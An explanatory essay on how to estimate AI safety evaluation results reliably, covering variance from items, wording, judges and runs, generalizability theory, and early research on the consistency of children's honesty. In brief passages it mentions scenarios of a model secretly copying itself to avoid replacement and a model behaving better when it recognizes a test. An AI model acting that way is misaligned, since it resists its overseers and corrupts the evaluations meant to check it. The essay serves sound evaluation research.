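# Repeated and varied testing as a way to estimate the safety of AI systems reliably

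## What a safety evaluation estimates and what can make it unstable

A safety evaluation tests how an AI system behaves in situations where its behaviour could do harm. In the most common kind, evaluators send hundreds or thousands of written requests to a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude), judge whether each response is acceptable, and report the results as a percentage. According to *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), these scores now shape pre-release testing, procurement guidelines, and model cards (the fact sheets that developers publish with their models), but people rarely check what the scores measure.

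Any such percentage is one of many that the same evaluator could have got. Different requests, another phrasing, a second try, a stricter marker or a later month would each have changed it somewhat, but the evaluator usually sees only one version. Repeated and varied testing means running the test many times and changing these things on purpose. The quirks of any single version then tend to average out, and the spread between versions shows how far to trust the result. An evaluation battery is a set of different tests given together in this way, usually with repeats. People who test schoolchildren, patients and job applicants have worked on this approach for more than a century, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

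### From one request to a score

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes Inspect, software for running evaluations. UK AISI's *Tutorial* splits an evaluation into a dataset of samples, a solver that produces an answer to each sample, and a scorer that grades the answers. An invented example of a sample is the request "Write a text message telling my elderly neighbour that her card is blocked and that she must send me her PIN."

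The request is an item, meaning one question, request or scenario in the test. The evaluator chose it from countless possible requests. She could have asked for a fake charity appeal instead, and the model might have treated that differently. How much this matters depends on what she wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes performance on the fixed set of questions in a test from performance across all similar questions. Evaluators often report one number without stating which of the two they are estimating. An evaluator who wants to draw conclusions about fraud requests in general needs to estimate the second, which has a wider margin of error because it includes the uncertainty from which items happened to be chosen.

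The wording can also vary. A request for the same scam message could appear as a blunt order, as a scene in a novel, in Portuguese, or with a list of answers to choose from, and each of these is a wording variant. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, compares the problem to school exams, where the same knowledge earns different marks depending on the test format.

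The request then goes to a model, whose name alone does not fully identify what is being tested. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), tells evaluators to record the model version and the company that hosts it. The same underlying model can have materially different abilities on different hosts, for instance because one host stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. Safeguards may be on or off, and the model may have a large or small allowance for reasoning before it answers. The test date also matters because a developer can change the version without changing the name.

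Chance also affects the results. At each step of a reply, a language model computes a probability for every word or fragment that could come next, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the draw. Raising it makes unlikely words turn up more often, lowering it favours the likeliest ones, and at zero the software always takes the top candidate. Each drawn word becomes part of the text that the model continues, so an early draw can determine the rest of the reply. For example, a reply that opens with "Sorry" will usually go on to refuse. Evaluators call one response to one item a run. Two runs of the same item can end differently, so some experimenters repeat the same prompt and count how often the model switches between refusing and complying. Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all the variation, according to the guide,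 partly because of the way a host batches requests together. And if the product will run at a higher temperature, a test at zero leaves out replies that its users will see.

The result also depends on who or what scores the reply. Suppose the model declines to write the scam message but explains, as a warning, that such messages usually include the name of a bank, a short deadline and a threat. One judge may mark this unsafe because it could be used as a recipe, while another may mark it safe because any consumer leaflet contains the same information. The judge may be a person or a language model with written instructions. If it is a model, the wording of its instructions and the randomness in its output can also change the score. The ready-made scorer in UK AISI's cybersecurity example uses the model under test as the judge unless the evaluator names another. Safety is harder to score than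 mathematics because safety benchmarks deal with "inherently normative, context-dependent constructs", as *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) puts it.

Finally, the evaluator also has to choose how to combine the results. Suppose she ran the item five times and got four refusals and one finished scam message. She can record a failure rate of 20%, "safe" because most runs were refusals, or "unsafe" because one failure is enough. All three are defensible, but they describe different things. She then averages over items, and sometimes somebody averages again over whole tests. HELM Safety, a public suite for language models, averages five benchmarks into one score, which readers commonly take as a measurement of how safe a model is.

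Measurement specialists call each feature of a test that could have been different a facet. Items, wordings, judges and occasions are all facets, and the theory of averaging deals with how much error each contributes and how many of each a test needs.

### Reliability and validity

A test is reliable if repeating it on the same thing gives the same result. It is valid if its score supports the conclusion people draw from it.

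Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model would secretly copy itself to another machine to avoid replacement. She describes the situation in a few paragraphs, asks the model a thousand times whether it would make the copy, and gets a no every time. This is about as reliable as a test of the model's answers can be, but she wanted to know what the model would do when working inside a company with access to its files. In *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) compare a question much like hers with the kind of input a working system would get. In that input, the news about the new model appears in one email among chat about lunch and a fire safety policy, with no stated dilemma and no pair of options to choose from. The system would have to notice the facts and then act, instead of describing what it would do. Asking the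 same question more times would not settle whether questionnaire answers carry over to such settings, which they concede is an open empirical question.

The construct is the attribute that evaluators want a score to capture, and construct validity is how well the test captures it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists separate questions about validity: whether the tasks cover the relevant ground, whether scores relate as they should to similar and distinct attributes, and whether scores support claims about future behaviour or behaviour in real use. A benchmark can reproduce its score perfectly and still fail on any of these. But validity does depend on repeatability. Stanford AIMS Lab argues that a procedure that gives a different result every time cannot be measuring anything about the model.

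Engineers call a system reliable if it does its job without failing, and researchers at Princeton used safety-engineering metrics for this kind of reliability in comments to NIST on AI agents. A test is reliable in a different sense, if it gives similar results when repeated, so a test can reliably measure an unreliable model. For example, if a model gives an unsafe answer at random on half its runs, a long enough test will put the rate near 50% every time.

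### What a system can do and what it tends to do

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines capability as what a system can do and propensity as what it tends to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a more careful definition of capability from philosophers, in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give the example of a model that knows how to instruct someone in making a bioweapon but refrains, and so has the capability without the propensity.

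Circumstances affect measurements of both capability and propensity, but they distort propensity measurements more. In a capability test, the evaluator knows to look for conditions that help the model succeed. If a model solves a problem once it gets clear instructions and more time to reason, then it can solve the problem, and its earlier failures were mostly due to the instructions. Evaluators call this search for good conditions elicitation. It is difficult and can go wrong.

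When a test measures propensity, one result doesn't cancel another. If a model refuses to write a scam message when asked bluntly but writes it when asked for a scene in a novel, both results are facts about the model. The question "How often does it help with fraud?" can't be answered without specifying who is asking, how they word the request, what conversation came before and which tools the model can use. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that moving from a test to a broad claim such as "this model is safe" requires assuming that behaviour carries over between situations. It also requires assuming that behaviour carries over when developers put the model inside a scaffold, the surrounding software that gives it tools and turns its text into actions.

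European rules partly account for this. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice calls for providers of general-purpose AI to examine propensities as well as capabilities. The code's text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, extends the assessment to the software around a model and the computing resources it will have, as far as providers can reasonably foresee them. Practical advice is somewhat less complete, as the guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science mostly covers capability tests and excludes propensity evaluations.

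More capability is better for the task at hand, but a propensity can be too strong as well as too weak. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) make this difference central to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. They illustrate it with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, but an over-cautious chooser takes the $10 and a reckless one goes for the $500. Similarly, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a list of harmful requests but is useless. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also warn that a single summary rate shifts with the mix of situations in the test and can conflate unwillingness with inability. For example, if a weak model agrees to write malware but produces code that does not run, a lenient judge may mistake it for a careful model.

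### The average, the single request and the worst case

People use a single percentage to estimate at least three different things. The first is the average rate of unsafe behaviour over all the requests that users send. The second is the rate on one particular request, such as a phrasing circulating on a forum. The third is the worst case, the highest rate that any request can produce.

Two hypothetical models, each tested on 1,000 requests, show how much the average failure rate can differ from the risk on individual requests. One model has a 1% chance of responding unsafely to each request. The other is always safe on 990 requests and always unsafe on the remaining ten. With one run per request, both will show about ten failures, a failure rate of about 1%. If the evaluator repeats the test, the second model fails on the same ten requests each time, while the first model's failures vary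 between runs. The models are equivalent for a company estimating its weekly number of bad responses, but they pose different risks if a user is determined to get an unsafe response. With the second model, a user who finds one of the ten requests gets an unsafe response every time. With the first, any request will eventually work, but the user has to send it about a hundred times on average.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a request's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a given behaviour. Repeated runs of one test item estimate that probability for that item but reveal little about the others. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) calls a single request-level estimate a poor proxy for behaviour in deployment, and treats average harm and worst-case harm on unseen requests as separate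 quantities to predict. Adding more items improves the estimate of average harm but helps much less with the worst case, since the worst request is probably not among them.

Rare failures make even the average failure rate hard to estimate. A failure that happens once in 100,000 responses has about a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 runs, but it will happen about a hundred times in a product that gives ten million responses. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) explains that direct testing lacks the resolution to measure such low rates. Severe behaviours tend to be the rare ones, and a plain count of failures also hides their severity, because it gives a rude remark and a working recipe for nerve gas the same weight.

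### Two honest evaluators and a 5% limit

The following case and its figures are invented. A bank wants to use a language model in its customer chat. It requires that no more than 5% of the model's responses to harmful requests be unsafe. To be careful, it hires two teams, one in Leeds and one in Lyon, and gives them the same model on the same day.

The Leeds team writes 200 short, direct requests. It tells its judge to mark a response unsafe if it contains something a person could use as it stands. The judge marks six responses (3%) unsafe, and the model passes. The Lyon team also writes 200 requests covering the same harms, but it sets half of them inside a story, a job or a longer conversation, reasoning that people with bad intentions seldom ask outright. It tells its judge to mark a response unsafe if it gives even part of the requested help. The judge marks 18 responses (9%) unsafe,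 and the model fails.

The bank asks the teams to exchange transcripts and score each other's.

| | Leeds judge | Lyon judge |
|---|---|---|
| Leeds requests | 6 of 200 (3%) | 9 of 200 (4.5%) |
| Lyon requests | 11 of 200 (5.5%) | 18 of 200 (9%) |

Changing only the judge or only the requests brings the Leeds result to within half a point of the limit, where a couple of responses would decide the verdict. The result fails clearly only when both are changed. The strict judge also makes more difference on the Lyon requests, presumably because a story draws out more responses that partly help, which are the ones the judges disagree on.

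Each team had already checked its result by rerunning its test the next day. Leeds got five unsafe responses and Lyon got 19, and both teams correctly concluded that their results were repeatable. But the reruns changed only the random draw and the date, not the requests or the judge. A hundred more reruns would have made each team more certain of its own estimate, which was 3% for Leeds and 9% for Lyon.

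To get further, the teams would have to pool their requests in roughly the proportions the bank expects from real customers, and have several judges score all the responses, with people checking a sample. The bank would also have to specify whether a partial answer counts as unsafe, and whether the 5% limit applies to the average or to each request, since it never wrote down either. The second question matters because a pooled average of 4% would not be very reassuring if one of the Lyon requests failed on every run.

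## The theory of averaging over tasks, raters and occasions

The Leeds and Lyon teams each had a repeatable result, but the two results differed by six points. People who set exams have studied this kind of disagreement since the early twentieth century. Their theory predicts how much a score would change under another version of the test, and how much more testing would steady it. Most of the mathematics is adding and dividing variances. A variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, is roughly the typical distance from the mean.

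### True score and error

Classical test theory, the oldest version, starts from one equation:

observed score = true score + error

The true score is the average that a person or a model would get over endless independent repetitions of the test, which nobody ever observes. It is "true" only for that procedure, so the same model has different true scores with a lenient judge and a strict one. The error is the difference between a particular result and the true score, and it averages out to zero over many repetitions.

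When an evaluator tests a group of models, the variance of the observed scores is the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors, provided the errors are uncorrelated with the true scores. Reliability is the share of the observed variance that comes from the true scores. It runs from 0, where the differences between models' observed scores are all noise, to 1, where they are all real. Since the true scores are hidden, testers have to estimate reliability, for example by giving the same models two equivalent tests and correlating the results.

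To turn a reliability into an error bar, multiply the standard deviation of the observed scores by the square root of (1 − reliability). Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a benchmark with a reliability of 0.90, on which models' scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. The typical error is then about 1.6 points, and a 95% interval extends about 3.2 points either side of each score. Two models less than 3.2 points apart could easily swap places on a rerun, even though a reliability of 0.90 sounds high.

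### Ten weak tests against one

Suppose the evaluator has several short tests of the same trait, and the scores on any two of them correlate at only 0.2. Each test is poor on its own, because only a fifth of the variance in its scores comes from the trait and the rest comes from error.

If she averages ten tests, the trait still contributes 0.2 to the variance, because it is the same in all ten. The errors differ from test to test, so they partly cancel. If they are independent, averaging ten tests cuts the error variance to a tenth, from 0.8 to 0.08, and the reliability of the average is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 0.71. With twenty tests, the error variance falls to 0.04 and the reliability rises to about 0.83.

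The general rule is the Spearman-Brown formula. If single tests correlate at r, the average of k tests has a reliability of

k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

A test that is nearly useless alone can be one part of a good measurement, which is the basic case against relying on a single test. The gains shrink as tests are added, though. Going from ten tests to twenty raises reliability by only 0.12, and the evaluator would need 36 tests to reach 0.90 and 76 to reach 0.95.

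The formula also applies to single questions. In a simulation by Stanford AIMS Lab, one graded response had a reliability of about 0.09, while a hundred together would have a reliability of about 0.91. Reliability rises less when the test being lengthened is already fairly reliable. For example, a 50-item benchmark with a reliability of 0.80 reaches 0.89 at 100 items and 0.94 at 200.

All of this assumes that the tests measure the same trait about equally well and that their errors are independent. Tests can easily share errors, though, since ten paraphrases of one scam request share anything odd about that request, and ten tests scored by one judge all reflect that judge's preferences. Averaging does not cancel these shared errors, and they can raise the correlation between the tests, which makes the formula overstate their reliability.

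### Splitting the error by source

Another weakness of classical theory is that it puts all error into one term. If the Leeds team had swapped the judge instead of rerunning its test the next day, it would have found a different amount of error and calculated a different reliability for the same test.

Generalizability theory gives each source of error its own term. Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser published the first article on it in 1963, according to Shavelson and Webb's review, *Generalizability Theory*. The three, with Harinder Nanda, set out the full theory in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972). Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, calls that book the defining treatment and cites his own 2001 book as a more recent one.

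The evaluator first lists the facets of the test and states which versions of each she would accept. She might accept any request for help with fraud, any natural phrasing, and any judge who applies the bank's definition of unsafe. The average score over all acceptable combinations is the universe score, which replaces the true score. In *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (1992), Brennan stresses that the investigator decides which versions to accept. For example, one researcher may accept only college instructors with a doctorate in English as essay graders and another may accept high school teachers, without either being wrong.

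The choice of which wordings to include can make a big difference. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied the theory to language models and tried five wordings of the instructions for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. One wording didn't ask the model to answer with a letter, so many replies ran on and got cut off. Without that wording, the choice of wording explained about 3% of the variance in the average score. Including it and marking the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised the figure to 70%. Messing excluded it, arguing that all wordings should ask for the same thing in the same answer format.

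A generalizability study, or G study, then estimates how much variance each facet causes. In the simplest design, every examinee answers every item and every judge scores every answer. The analyst can then separate how much average scores differ between examinees, between items and between judges. The remaining variation includes interactions. For example, one examinee may write unusually well about sport, or one judge may be harsh only on jokes.

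Brennan gives an invented example in which Mary Smith wants to use essays to measure writing ability. The middle column of the table below shows the variance components for one essay marked by one rater. The right-hand column shows them for a student's average over three essays, all marked by the same two raters.

| Source of variation | One essay, one rater | Three essays, two raters |
|---|---|---|
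| Students | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Essay topics | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Raters | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Student by topic | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Student by rater | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Topic by rater | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Everything else | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The right-hand column is a decision study, or D study, which needs no new data. Smith plans to average over three topics and two raters, so she divides the topic components by three, the rater components by two, and any component involving both by six. All the rows except the first are error, and they add up to 0.12. The square root, 0.35, is the standard error of a student's score.

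She can now compare designs before paying for any of them. Three essays with two raters take six readings per student. If six raters read a single essay instead, the same variance components would give a standard error of about 0.49, because an unlucky topic would affect the student's whole score. Six essays read by one rater would give 0.34. In her case the topics matter more than the raters, and Brennan notes that using more than three raters helps her very little.

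A G study may also need repeated runs of each item. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that with only one run per item, an analyst can't tell whether a model is particularly weak on that item or did badly by chance.

### Ranking models and measuring one model

In Smith's example, some of the error doesn't matter if she only wants to know who writes best. A hard topic or a strict rater lowers everyone's mark, so the order stays the same. Only the interactions with students can change the order, and they add up to 0.09 of the total error of 0.12. Brennan calls the 0.09 relative error and the 0.12 absolute error.

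AI evaluators need to make the same distinction. If four models face the same requests and the same judge, a harsh judge may not change their ranking. But the harshness raises the measured failure rates, so a leaderboard can rank the models correctly and still have failure rates too inaccurate to show the bank whether one model fails more than 5% of the time.

Generalizability theory has two reliability coefficients, one for ranking and one for estimating score levels. Both divide the variance of the universe scores by that variance plus the error variance. Smith gets 0.74 for ranking, which uses relative error, and 0.68 for levels, which uses absolute error.

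Both coefficients depend on how much the examinees differ as well as on how precise the test is. Suppose a safety test measures each model's failure rate with a standard error of 2 points, and the models' real failure rates have a standard deviation of 10 points. The variances are 4 and 100, so the reliability is 100/104, or 0.96. If every developer then trains its models to refuse the same requests, and the standard deviation of the real rates falls to 1 point, the test is just as precise but its reliability drops to 1/5, or 0.20.

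A low coefficient may mean that the models are all about equally safe, not that the test is bad. Ranking them would then be pointless, but checking them against a limit could still work well. Conversely, adding a few old, less safe models to the comparison would raise the coefficient without improving the test. The standard error is the relevant measure for checking one model against one limit. Brennan advises that error variances should almost always be reported alongside coefficients.

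Stanford AIMS Lab shows that reliability for the strongest models collapses once they pass nearly every item on a benchmark, because the items then carry almost no information about differences among them. A reliability coefficient calculated over a wide range of models can stay high and hide this. The remedy is harder items, chosen to suit the models being compared.

### A 400-request test with invented numbers

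Suppose a model gives unsafe responses to about 14% of harmful requests, and a company has set a limit of 10%. Each rating is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. A pilot study has produced these variance components:

| Source | Variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 0.04 | Some requests get unsafe responses more often than others |
| Wording | 0.0004 | Some styles of phrasing raise or lower the whole rate, typically by 2 points |
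| Judge | 0.0009 | Some judges are stricter overall, typically by 3 points |
| Item by judge | 0.02 | Judges disagree about particular requests |
| Residual | 0.06 | Chance and everything else, treated as independent for each rating |

The wording and judge components look negligible. But the evaluator writes 400 requests in one style, runs each once and has one judge score them. The variance of her average is

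0.04/400 + 0.0004/1 + 0.0009/1 + 0.02/400 + 0.06/400 = 0.0016

and the standard error is the square root, 0.040, or 4 points. Four fifths of the variance comes from the two smallest components, since they are the only ones that she has not divided by 400.

The usual formula divides the standard deviation of the 400 ratings by the square root of 400, which gives a standard error of 0.017. This leaves out how much another judge or style would have shifted all the ratings, because ratings from one judge and one style can't show that. The model is more than two of these standard errors over the limit, so it clearly fails by this measure. When the standard error includes variation between judges and styles, the model is one standard error over, and another judge might well have passed it.

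She might respond by writing ten times as many requests. With 4,000 requests, the standard error falls only to 0.036, but the usual formula understates it as 0.005, so the model now appears to be about seven standard errors over the limit. Running the original 400 requests ten times each would be no better, with a standard error of 0.038.

Instead she could use 100 items, put each in four wordings, and have four judges score all the responses. That is again 400 responses, and the standard error is 0.029. She has fewer items, which costs her something, but averaging over judges and wordings gains more. (If the residual came entirely from the model's random draws, which all four judges see, the figure would be 0.030.)

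Having four judges score everything takes 1,600 ratings, which may be expensive. A cheaper design keeps all 400 items but gives each one a single wording and a single judge, using each of the four wordings and four judges equally often. The standard error is then 0.025, with the same 400 responses and 400 ratings as the original design. But when no two judges score the same response, it is hard to tell why their scores differ. An evaluator could run a small crossed pilot to estimate the variance components, then spread the main test over as many items, wordings and judges as possible.

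Messing found the same pattern in real data. He had language models judge 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models answered better. A 95% interval should contain the correct value 95% of the time. The usual intervals, from one judge and one wording, did reasonably well with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the correct value only 78% of the time. The correct value was the average over his three judges and five wordings, so this tests whether the intervals allow for the choice of judge and wording, but not whether the judges were right.

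MMLU allows a stricter check because it has an answer key. Messing used it to compare ways of allocating a fixed budget of model calls. Running each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as following a D study, which used the budget for new questions first. The best allocation depends on the test, however. In a safety benchmark, Messing found that the choice of judge was the largest source of variance.

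The variance components are estimates, and some are rough. If judges' average strictness follows a bell curve, four judges narrow the judge variance only to between a third of the estimate and fourteen times it. The theory also assumes that judges are drawn at random from all possible judges, which no one does. Brennan concedes that random sampling is seldom literally true in any field but defends it as a useful idealization. The exact standard errors are therefore somewhat doubtful, but the advice to use more than one judge holds over most of that range of judge variance.

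### Fixed benchmarks and wider populations

Generalizability theory calls a facet fixed when the evaluator does not want to generalize over it. For example, if a regulator named one official judge, other judges' opinions would not matter. If Smith cares only about her three essay topics, a student's special gift for one of them stops being error and becomes part of what she wants to measure. Brennan calculates that her coefficient for ranking then rises from 0.74 to 0.88, because she is making a narrower claim from the same test.

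The same choice underlies the distinction in NIST's February 2026 report (AI 800-3) between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a benchmark's own questions, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions. The two estimates are usually close, but their error bars differ. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy. This interval is too wide for benchmark accuracy because it includes variation in difficulty between questions as uncertainty, even though the questions are fixed.

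In the invented 400-request test, the standard error falls to 0.012 when the result is meant to cover only those exact requests, in that wording and with that judge, because only the residual is left. Running each request ten times would reduce it to 0.004, but still only for those requests. NIST found that some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer choosing between two such models would have evidence that one is better at the test, but not that it is better at the kind of work the test represents.

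For generalized accuracy, NIST recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model, a regression that jointly estimates each AI system's performance and each question's difficulty, treating the questions as a sample from a larger population. It usually models the odds of a correct answer instead of the percentage, which keeps predicted rates between 0% and 100%. It resembles item response theory, which also estimates the difficulty of each question. The mixed model requires more assumptions than a simple average, some of which the analyst can check against the data. NIST found that when the assumptions hold, the model gives similar estimates with narrower intervals.

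NIST tried the method on 22 language models and three capability benchmarks. The models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems. On the first set, word problems about small tables, their results tended to be consistent on each question but varied a lot between questions. On the second, which asked whether arguments were logically valid, their results were less consistent on each question and varied less between questions. More questions would therefore improve the first estimate, while more runs would help with the second, which an evaluator could not have learned from the averages alone. On a set of difficult science questions, the writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models, so an evaluator can't safely balance a test by how hard the questions look to her.

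### Tests that are too expensive to repeat

Advice to use more tasks, raters and occasions is not much help when a single task can cost hundreds of dollars, as it can with AI agents that work for hours. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present a UK AISI method for this situation, which they say works with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation.

Evaluation data are nested, with runs belonging to items, items to subdomains such as phishing, and subdomains to domains such as fraud. A hierarchical model handles this structure through partial pooling, which moves each group's estimate toward the overall average, and moves it further when the group has less data. Treating each group separately would give noisy estimates for the small groups, and averaging all the data together would hide the differences between groups.

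Suppose a model fails about 10% of the time across most kinds of request, but fails three of six runs on phishing, a raw rate of 50%. If the other kinds of request are similar enough to count as 20 extra phishing runs with a 10% failure rate, the pooled estimate is (2 + 3) / (20 + 6), or 19%. With 300 failures in 600 phishing runs, the same calculation gives 49%, because the 600 actual runs far outweigh the 20 extra ones.

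The method is Bayesian. The analyst starts with a range of plausible values, called a prior, and updates it with the data to get a probability for every possible failure rate. Luettgau and colleagues argue that such probabilities suit safety limits better than single figures. If the limit is a 25% failure rate, it makes little sense to treat 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as dangerous when the uncertainty is several points wide. An evaluator could instead report a 60% chance that the model is over the limit, and the company would have to decide in advance how much risk it will accept.

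In safety work, partial pooling risks understating a real problem. If the model really is much worse on phishing than on anything else, six runs are too few to establish it, and the pooled estimate of its failure rate will be too low. The estimate depends on how well results in one domain predict results in another, which is a fact about AI systems that can't be worked out in advance from the statistics. An evaluator who sees three failures in six would do better to run more phishing tests than to trust either the raw rate of 50% or the pooled estimate of 19%.

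### Errors that every test shares

Averaging removes an error only if the error changes from one measurement to the next. Stanford AIMS Lab compares a constant error to a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so that a thousand readings agree perfectly and are all wrong.

A language model used as a judge may give higher scores to long answers, answers like its own, or whichever of two answers it sees first. Suppose a judge tends to rate wordy refusals as safer, and it scores all ten of the weak tests that correlate at 0.2, so wordy models gain on every test. If this bias accounts for half of the correlation, the trait contributes 0.1 of each test's variance, the judge's bias 0.1 and ordinary error 0.8. Spearman-Brown gives a reliability of 0.71 for the ten tests, but only 36% of the variance in their average comes from the trait. As tests are added, the reliability approaches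 1, but the trait's share never exceeds half.

The evaluator can often fix this by varying whatever the tests have in common. If she uses judges with different preferences, their errors partly average out. If a judge prefers whichever answer comes first, she can show it each pair in both orders. This cancels the preference and also reveals it, because the judge's choice will change with the order. But she can only vary things she has thought of, and every available option may have the same fault. If all the available judges learned to prefer wordy refusals, twenty of them will all make the same error.

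The items can also share an error. Messing gives the example of a toxicity benchmark that omits coded hate speech, which would produce a precise estimate of the wrong thing. All items in a safety test are also alike in being part of a test, so if a model behaves better whenever it recognizes one, adding items will only make its inflated score more precise. Agreement among the items cannot reveal such an error, so the evaluator has to compare the scores with evidence from outside the test, such as answers that people have labelled carefully or records of what the model did in use.

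## What research on human testing found about single tests

In the 1920s, psychologists gave schoolchildren tests much like the ten hypothetical weak tests that correlated at 0.2. The argument over what the results meant lasted about sixty years, and evaluators of AI systems now face the same question when two safety tests disagree.

### The honesty tests

In *Studies in the Nature of Character* (1928), Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May asked whether a child who is dishonest in one situation is also dishonest in others. They gave more than 10,000 schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, steal and lie with no apparent risk of getting caught, and secretly recorded what the children did (Krahé, *Personality and Social Psychology*, 1992). They tested each kind of dishonesty in several ways. For example, a child might have a chance to steal money at a party, during a game or in a classroom.

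The correlations between the tests ranged from −0.003 to 0.312. Even at the highest correlation, one test accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in another, so catching a child in one kind of deceit was little help in predicting the other kinds. Hartshorne and May concluded that there was little evidence of a general disposition towards dishonesty. They thought that whether a child deceives depends mainly on the situation, and that psychologists should study which features of situations encourage deceit.

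The other interpretation is that honesty is a real trait but any single test measures it badly, just as one exam question is a poor measure of how much history a pupil knows. Several tests combined would then be much more reliable than any one of them. By the Spearman-Brown formula, ten tests that correlate with each other at 0.1 have a combined reliability of 0.53, which rises to 0.81 if they correlate at 0.3.

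A high figure for the battery doesn't show which reading is right, though, because the formula counts everything the tests don't share as error, whether it comes from chance or from the situation. Suppose one girl always takes money when she can but never cheats in class, and another always cheats but never steals. Both are completely predictable, but the two tests give opposite results about which of them is dishonest. Repeating the same test would help show which reading is right. A child who stole at one party will probably steal at the next if the low correlations come from the situation, but may well not if they come from chance.

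In 1937 Gordon Allport, an early theorist of personality, objected that Hartshorne and May had themselves decided that lying and stealing were signs of one trait. A child might lie to escape punishment but have no reason to steal because she has plenty of pocket money. Allport also objected that correlations across a group reveal little about any one member. Krahé illustrates this with four people, two of whom change their behaviour dramatically between situations while the other two stay the same. The changes reorder the group, which makes the correlation low even though half its members were perfectly consistent.

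### Averages over many days

Walter Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* (1968) turned the dispute into a crisis for personality psychology. Mischel argued that researchers had found little of the consistency that traits were supposed to produce, and that behaviour depends largely on the situation, including which actions are rewarded.

Seymour Epstein replied in "The Stability of Behavior" (1979) that researchers had been comparing single acts, which are too unreliable to correlate with anything. He treated each day as one item in a long test. In the first of his four studies, people reported their emotions every day for a month. For pleasant emotions such as happiness and calm, the average correlation between the first day and the second was 0.36. Between the average of all the odd days and the average of all the even days, it was 0.88. The Spearman-Brown formula gives almost the same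 result, a combined reliability of 0.89 for 14 days that correlate at 0.36.

Epstein's other studies make it less likely that self-reports are stable only because people describe themselves in a stable way. In the second study, a friend or classmate recorded each person's impulsive and sociable behaviour for 14 days. The third used objective measures over 12 days, such as heart rate and whether a student borrowed a pencil from the tutor. In both studies, stability rose with the number of days. In the fourth, two-week averages of behaviour correlated substantially with standard personality questionnaires.

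Epstein's first study also shows that comparing two single observations can mislead. Reports of self-punishment on the first two days correlated at −0.04, while reports of discharging tension correlated at 0.81. A researcher with only those two days would have concluded that the first tendency was nonexistent and the second very stable. When Epstein averaged the reports over the whole month, the differences largely disappeared, and the correlations were between about 0.70 and 0.90. However, averaging worked better for some people than for others. When Epstein calculated the stability of pleasant emotions for each person separately, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.95.

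Rushton, Brainerd and Pressley (1983) extended the argument to child development. According to Krahé, they argued that many links between what children think and what they do, such as the one between moral judgement and altruism, appeared weak because studies had taken too few measurements.

### What an average can't predict

Epstein held that a single act is mostly specific to its situation and that a trait predicts only the average over many acts. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter, argues that this average is what people usually want to know, for instance when they choose a roommate or an employee. But it also concedes a good deal to Mischel, because averages predict other averages and are much less useful for predicting what someone will do on a given occasion.

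Suppose, based on Epstein's figures for pleasant emotions, that reports from any two days correlate at 0.36. An average of 14 days' reports then correlates at 0.57 with the report for next Tuesday, and an average over an endless number of days would reach only 0.60, the square root of 0.36. More data barely helps after the first two weeks because the rest of the variation comes from whatever is particular to that Tuesday. Similarly, an AI agent's average failure rate is a poor guide to whether it will delete a customer's database when a particular backup fails.

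Mischel and Philip Peake continued the argument in 1982 with data on students' conscientiousness and friendliness. Averaging over occasions made each behaviour look more stable, as Epstein had predicted, but averaging over different behaviours did not raise consistency across situations nearly as much. For example, a student might reliably hand in essays on time but reliably miss appointments. One would expect this if the situation explains much of the disagreement between single tests. Mischel and Peake objected that averaging across situations discards information about how a person responds to each one.

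Other psychologists reanalysed the same data and got substantially higher consistency. Krahé concludes that stability over time and consistency across situations are more closely related than Mischel and Peake had suggested, and that averaging can improve the evidence for both. But averaging does not always help. In a study of children over eight weeks, Moskowitz (1982) recorded five behaviours as signs of dominance and five as signs of dependency. The average of four dominance behaviours predicted the fifth better than any one of them did, but averaging across the dependency behaviours gave little coherence. So someone has to check that similar-sounding behaviours go together before combining them into a battery.

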